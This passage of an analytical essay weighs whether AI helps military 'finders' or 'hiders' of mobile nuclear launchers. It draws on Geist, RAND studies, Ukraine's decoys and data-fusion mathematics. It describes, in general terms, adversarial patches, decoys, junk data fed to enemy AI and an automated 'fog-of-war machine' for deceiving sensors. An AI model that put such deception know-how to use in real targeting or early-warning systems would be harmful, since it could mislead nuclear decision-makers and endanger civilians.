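Zhang and colleagues recommend data fusion, which combines readings from different sensors, because a printed patch that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar. If three sensors each miss a launcher 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time. A system that reports a launcher only when at least two sensors agree will miss it 2.8 percent of the time.

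The choice of rule also affects false positives. Suppose each of three sensors independently reports a launcher that isn't there 1 percent of the time. A system that accepts a report from any one sensor will be wrong about 3 percent of the time, while one that requires all three to agree will be wrong one time in a million. But in the second system, an enemy who wants to hide a launcher has to fool only one sensor. Similarly, in early warning, requiring every sensor to agree protects against a phantom attack but makes a real attack easier to hide.

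The sensors' errors may not be independent either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not properly predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was trying to fool the system, but the situation was unusual for all of its sensors, so a majority vote among them might also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a fusion system keep following an object even when its sensors disagree about what the object is.

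An enemy can also look for a disguise that fools every sensor. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) used digital tests and recorded ship movements to study how a port could recognise explosive drone boats. Adversarial patches hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 percent of attempts. Radar would still detect it, so a system could catch the boat by sounding an alarm when radar detects a boat and the camera does not. None of the 420 patch configurations made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. An ordinary disguise gets past both sensors, because both detect a boat and the camera classifies it as a fishing boat. Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with fishing boats, and some of the boats in such attacks carried dummies as crew.

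Reifschneider's remedy is to check whether a boat moves like the kind of boat it appears to be. In simulations, boats disguised as recreational craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, and a limit on how fast a boat may close in on the port caught 94 to 95 percent of them. An attacker can stay under the limit, but must then take at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. Combined with a speed limit, the check also flagged 12.3 percent of innocent recreational boats. A similar check on land would force a missile launcher disguised as a lorry to move the way lorries do.

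### Decoys in Ukraine

In the RAND experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested only false negatives, leaving decoys and other false positives for future work. They did not test any missile-warning sensors. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence on decoys.

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the replicas and passed on their locations, and within a few weeks Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them. That count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in advertising the success. Russia also sends cheap unarmed drones alongside armed ones so that Ukraine wastes ammunition on them. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that these decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was launching.

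Russia also seems to have tried to confuse image recognition. In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. If so, tyres may do what RAND's computed patches could not. But they did not keep the bombers safe in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones close to several Russian air bases and destroyed about ten warplanes, according to American officials. The planes were parked in the open at bases whose locations were well known.

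Ukraine's wooden launchers show that an army with drones overhead can still mistake a cheap replica for a weapon. This is encouraging for states that rely on mobile nuclear launchers, and those states would gain more from each mistake than Ukraine did. Russia could miss some HIMARS and continue the war, but a country trying to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal may lose cities if it misses a few launchers. But nuclear launchers are few, and a rival can study their bases, escorts and crews for years, so a decoy has to withstand much closer scrutiny than a wooden rocket launcher seen briefly by a drone. A commander may risk a cruise missile on a doubtful target, while a government planning a nuclear first strike would presumably want better evidence.

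The war in Ukraine provides much less evidence about early warning. Decoy drones are the closest thing to a phantom attack, but they arrive during real raids, and a Ukrainian crew that shoots at one wastes only ammunition. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, which propeller drones don't produce.

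## Why does Geist think AI will help those who hide?

Edward Geist argues that AI favours the hider. Although Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers fooled Russian drone crews, his case rests mostly on theory about what any computer can do with unreliable information. Many nuclear specialists instead expect AI and plentiful sensors to expose the submarines and mobile launchers in second-strike forces.

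### The expectation that nothing can hide

This expectation is older than current AI. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with a ground offensive of only about 100 hours. Precision weapons and good reconnaissance worked so well that many officers thought they would soon be able to see the whole battlefield. Herbert Lin (2025) recalls some of their predictions in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book on the subject. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period is over, and Ukraine's decoys suggest that he was too optimistic.

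Nuclear specialists have made similar forecasts about AI. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator of New START, who wrote in 2021 that retaliatory forces were becoming vulnerable because rivals could combine sensors everywhere with big-data analysis. The strategist Paul Bracken expected AI to merge data from many kinds of sensors, making it more useful than it would be separately. James Johnson thought AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear weapons faster, cheaper and more effective, which might let an attacker destroy them without using nuclear weapons.

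People still argue this side of the debate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that the danger comes from one power's AI getting well ahead of another's. Carnegie Endowment scholars Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI's most significant effect on global security depends on whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence.

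### From amateur hoaxes to automated deception

Geist set out his reply in *Military Deception* (2019), an article he wrote with his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal. They called it wishful thinking to believe that information technology must favour "finders" over "hiders". A deceiver has a natural advantage, because he knows the truth and can assume the enemy is looking for signs of it.

Although deception can be useful, Geist and Blumenthal explain that military planners have usually improvised it. In the Second World War, Britain's deception planners worked like students preparing a prank, though they still convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. Commanders also hesitate to divert troops and equipment from fighting to deception, which does more harm than good if the enemy sees through it.

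Geist and Blumenthal thought machine learning could make deception systematic. Generative adversarial networks, which had come up at RAND's San Francisco workshop, had already produced convincing photographs of people who do not exist. The same method could produce fake sensor readings of military equipment.

In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist applies these ideas to nuclear forces and connects them to theoretical computer science. He argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence and strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

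### Why more data may not help

Geist's argument begins with the unreliability of the data. As Lin recounts it, reports of troop movements may be enemy disinformation, a faulty sensor may distort the data from a missile test, and a weather forecaster may be drunk. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to believe, but can't get it from the reports themselves, because any report that seems to confirm it may be false too.

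Suppose a satellite picture shows a launcher in a forest, while intercepted radio messages indicate that its crew is at their base. Either the launcher or the radio traffic could be fake. A spy's report would show which only if the analyst already had reason to trust the spy. If the analyst wrongly trusts the radio messages, collecting more of them will only increase the analyst's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

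Some sources are less doubtful than others. Intelligence services can check a source's reports against events they later confirm, and some physical facts are hard to fake. But the hider controls much of what a rival sees in peacetime, so a source's record of accuracy may be part of the deception.

The next step concerns computation. Data fusion has to work out which reports from different sensors refer to the same object. As an illustration, suppose a satellite photographs ten identical launchers twice, and they move in between. The number of ways to match the vehicles in one picture with those in the other is:

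10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

A third picture squares that number, to about 13 trillion. With 20 vehicles, two pictures alone allow about 2.4 quintillion matchings.

Computers can quickly find the best match between two pictures without trying every combination, even when there are many. Matching three or more becomes hard if the score for a match depends on all the pictures together, as it does when the computer checks whether a vehicle kept a steady speed. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

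*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND report by Zachary Burdette, Geist and five others, treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic military contests. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report classes data fusion as NP-hard and concludes that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time. An extra sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also adds to the calculation. Lin says the demand for computing grows faster than anyone can supply it. A calculation that would take a billion years is useless to an attacker, who needs the answer before the launchers move again.

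Geist sometimes treats these two problems as one. In a December 2023 radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters*, he said that reasoning under uncertainty is computationally intractable, and that a bigger computer therefore cannot make up for missing knowledge. Intractability is a shortage of time, which a bigger computer or a better method can at least reduce, but no computer can supply missing knowledge without new observations.

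### What the hider knows

The hider also has the advantage of knowing its own forces. If Nation A builds sensors to find Nation B's launchers and submarines, Lin expects B to respond. B knows its own weapons' strengths and weaknesses, so it can simulate A's attack and test countermeasures against it, while A must plan without knowing what B will do. In the precedents Lin gives, air forces responded to radar by flying bombers low, jamming the radar and dropping strips of reflective material called chaff. Missile designers responded to missile defences by adding multiple warheads and devices to help them get through.

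B's advantage is limited because B does not know how A's AI works. B has to test its decoys against its own guess at that system, and a decoy that works in those tests may not work against the real one.

Geist's "fog-of-war machine" would be an automated system that uses the hider's knowledge to plan deception and confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts. ScienceBlog describes it as battle-management software for deception. It would direct decoys, schedule real movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces on purpose. The software would calculate how to cause the most confusion within a budget, and would keep adjusting the plan as conditions changed.

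Armies are already working on parts of this. Corn writes in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) that developers are using generative AI to produce false radar, sound and heat signatures meant for other machines rather than for people. Singer and Graham report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025) that China's army trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed junk data to enemy AI. This training is evidence that China is interested in these methods, but it doesn't show that they work.

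A fog-of-war machine would also create a new target. It would need data on which launchers are real, and an enemy who stole that data would not need sensors to find the launchers.

### Deception that misleads and deception that confuses

The Pas-de-Calais operation made the Germans believe something false, but deception can also leave the enemy with no firm belief. Geist and Blumenthal call this "ambiguity-increasing" deception. Their example is a computer-generated picture that spread online in 2019, which looks at first glance like a cluttered room but contains no recognisable objects. They suggest an army could create the same effect on a battlefield with decoys, fake signals and careful placement of real equipment.

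Geist argues that software for detecting fakes would probably help little, because it has to learn from genuine examples. A hider can deny the enemy those examples by mixing artificial features into its real radio traffic, so that the genuine signals also look partly fake.

Confusing the enemy suits nuclear forces better than telling a single false story. A false story may fail once the enemy learns the truth, but an enemy who knows that most of the launchers in a forest are fake still has to work out which ones. Geist and Lohn left open in 2018 how to make an attacker doubt its AI without revealing the deception. Confusion offers an answer, because a state could announce that it has hundreds of decoys, or let a rival find some, and still keep the real launchers' positions secret.

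Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A state has 10 launchers and 90 decoys. A rival's detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the decoys, so it raises 9 correct alerts and 4.5 false ones on average. The share of alerts that are correct is:

9 / (9 + 4.5) ≈ 67 percent

Now the state improves its decoys, and the detector flags 60 percent of them. It still finds 9 launchers, but it also raises 54 false alerts:

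9 / (9 + 54) ≈ 14 percent

The detector still recognises launchers as well as before, but six in seven of its alerts are now false. If an attacker needs three warheads for each site, the attack grows from about 41 warheads to 189. The detector also still misses one launcher in ten on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it flags all ten launchers is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰).

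A second sensor could undo much of this. Suppose it flags 90 percent of launchers but only 5 percent of the improved decoys, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the attacker counts only sites that both sensors flag, it gets 8.1 launchers and 2.7 decoys on average, so 75 percent of its alerts are correct. The improved decoys therefore have to fool every sensor the attacker has. But the attacker now misses about two launchers, which could be enough to deter it.

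### Does the mathematics protect the hider?

Lin admires the book but points out two ways around its computational argument. First, a proof that a problem is intractable applies to the worst case, which a commander may never face. Launchers have a limited top speed and keep to roads that can bear their weight, so a program can use these facts to rule out most of the possibilities. Second, a finder may settle for an approximate answer. Some hard problems have fast methods that guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one, such as a factor of two.

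*10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. The theory's results mostly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. Finding one state's 100 launchers is a problem of fixed size, and the finder's method only has to work for that state.

Geist and Blumenthal had already given part of the answer in 2019. Approximate methods sometimes give wrong answers, and a fog-of-war machine could look for the situations in which they do. An enemy has a reason to create these worst cases, which would otherwise arise only by chance. Approximation also depends on assumptions that a hider can deliberately violate. Geist and Blumenthal add that some analysts consider the usual fusion methods unsound, in which case those methods might give wrong answers even with good data.

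This reply is only partly persuasive. To exploit a flaw in a secret program, the hider has to guess what the flaw is and then reproduce the conditions that trigger it with real trucks on real roads. Researchers have had difficulty fooling aerial cameras with printed patterns, so this may not be easy.

A guarantee of a nearly optimal answer may also help the finder less than it seems to. The factor of two applies to the score the program maximises, such as how well its picture fits the sensor reports. A picture can fit the reports almost perfectly and still put the launchers in the wrong places, especially if some reports are false.

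Geist's computational argument is thus weaker than his argument about information. If two arrangements of launchers and decoys would produce exactly the same sensor readings, no program can tell them apart, however fast it runs. Computer science cannot settle whether hiders can achieve this, because it depends on heat, weight, radar echoes and the habits of crews.

### What stronger AI changes

AI has improved a great deal since Geist's book came out, faster than most people expected, which helps hiders produce better fakes. Geist told KBIA that the "generative AI revolution" was making AI's potential for military deception more apparent, and he considered this the main development to worry about.

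Better AI helps finders too. It can notice weaker clues, try more explanations of the same data and decide where to send a drone for another look. Deciding where to look matters most to Geist's argument, because a new observation can supply the missing knowledge. The 2026 RAND report nevertheless keeps to his position. According to ScienceBlog, it holds that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

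In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, describes obstacles to tracking missile submarines that better software would not remove. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but they have little room for batteries, and water makes it hard to send reports in real time. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. But Horowitz also says the danger to second-strike forces would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has advanced faster, so the argument that submarines can stay hidden now depends more on the limits of batteries and communications.

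Unequal progress in AI could be worse for the hider than fast progress. A country with weaker AI would test its decoys against its own detection system and might conclude that they work, even though a rival's better system could identify them as decoys. It would no longer know how visible its launchers were. Geist's argument is most convincing for rivals with similar technology, such as the United States and China, and less convincing for North Korea or Pakistan facing a much stronger power.

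The book contains little about such cases. Its coverage of non-Western perspectives is limited, and it does not discuss South Asia or the Middle East in any depth. This is a serious gap, because the quality of decoys matters most to countries with small arsenals.

### Would a deception-dominant world be safer?

Geist and Blumenthal foresaw a deception-dominant world, in which hiding and faking work so well that states can no longer gauge the military balance. They did not expect better deception simply to favour defence. It helps attackers in some circumstances, and it does not protect defenders from attacks that succeed. In a New Scientist review that the bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes, Simon Ings says this world favours "those who seek to confound" rather than either side.

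In 2019 Geist and Blumenthal called this "a formula for a more jittery world". A state that knows its rival is hiding something will feel insecure even if its own reconnaissance is good. It will spend more, watch more closely and wear out its forces by keeping them ready. Honest attempts at openness may also fail, because neither side can be sure the other isn't staging a deception. If one country displays 100 launchers and says it has no more, its rival may still plan for 300.

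The book's message sounds more hopeful. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes Geist to mean that fog-of-war machines could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. When the KBIA interviewer asked about his "tempered optimism", Geist said that unjustified pessimism helps nobody, but he did not predict that things would turn out well. He said that governments should hedge sensibly, including against threats they do not yet take seriously.

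The warning and the optimism are compatible if they concern different dangers. Hidden launchers make a disarming first strike less likely to succeed, which improves first-strike stability. But hiding them also makes it hard to tell how many weapons a rival has, which harms arms race stability. Countries could therefore be safer from surprise attack but still spend heavily on weapons and fear their rivals.

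Some tension remains, because first-strike stability depends on what leaders believe. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's observation that it is hard to prove a deception will work. A government that cannot test its decoys against the enemy's real AI may still fear a first strike even if its launchers are safe. Its rival may trust a faulty detector and attack. Lonergan similarly calls opacity, which she links closely to deception, a fundamental obstacle to deterrence, because each side must be able to judge the other's capability and intentions.

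*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* helps to explain why the hider's confidence matters. Horowitz argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike force, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in nuclear systems. Insecure states may be more tempted by automation, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. If fog-of-war machines made such states feel secure, they could keep slower procedures and leave more of the judgement to people. They would lose this benefit if they did not trust the machines, even if the machines worked.

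Horowitz presents this as a prediction for future evidence to test, and gives a reason it might fail. Autocratic leaders who distrust their own officers may want to automate nuclear forces no matter how safe their weapons are. He also expects people to trust a technology too much at first, then too little, until experience brings their expectations in line with its performance. The first stage would be the most dangerous for launcher hunting, because an attacker might trust a detector that good decoys could defeat.

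Decoys can also endanger civilians. In the illustration above, better decoys draw fire to about 50 more places, and people may live near those places. Corn asks who is legally responsible when a deception sends an enemy's weapon toward civilians. Someone who takes control of the weapon and directs it at civilians is responsible, but the law is much less clear about someone who only misleads the enemy's targeting system. The book has few specific proposals for crisis management or arms control that might limit such dangers.

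### From hidden launchers to false warnings

The technology that gives a decoy the radar echo or heat of a real launcher could also help someone imitate a missile attack. The KBIA interviewer asked Geist about the possibility of a skilled group convincing the United States and Russia that each is attacking the other. Geist replied that this "remains pretty difficult", at least for now, partly because of how governments confirm an attack.

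His own theory supports that answer. A country that hides launchers controls the ground they move on and can arrange what a rival's satellites see. Someone who fakes an attack has to produce the right signals in the victim's sensors, which the victim knows better, so the advantage shifts to the defender. An intruder already inside the warning network could regain some of that advantage.

An attacker who is unsure where the launchers are has a reason to hold back, but confusion has a different effect on leaders who are unsure whether missiles are coming. They may wait, which prevents a war if the alarm is false. If the attack is real, they could lose the missiles they had planned to launch under attack. Geist told KBIA that a nuclear war might be winnable if a president took a real attack for a false alarm and did not retaliate until it was too late. A government that fears this could resist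 any policy of waiting, particularly if it doubts that its hidden forces would survive.
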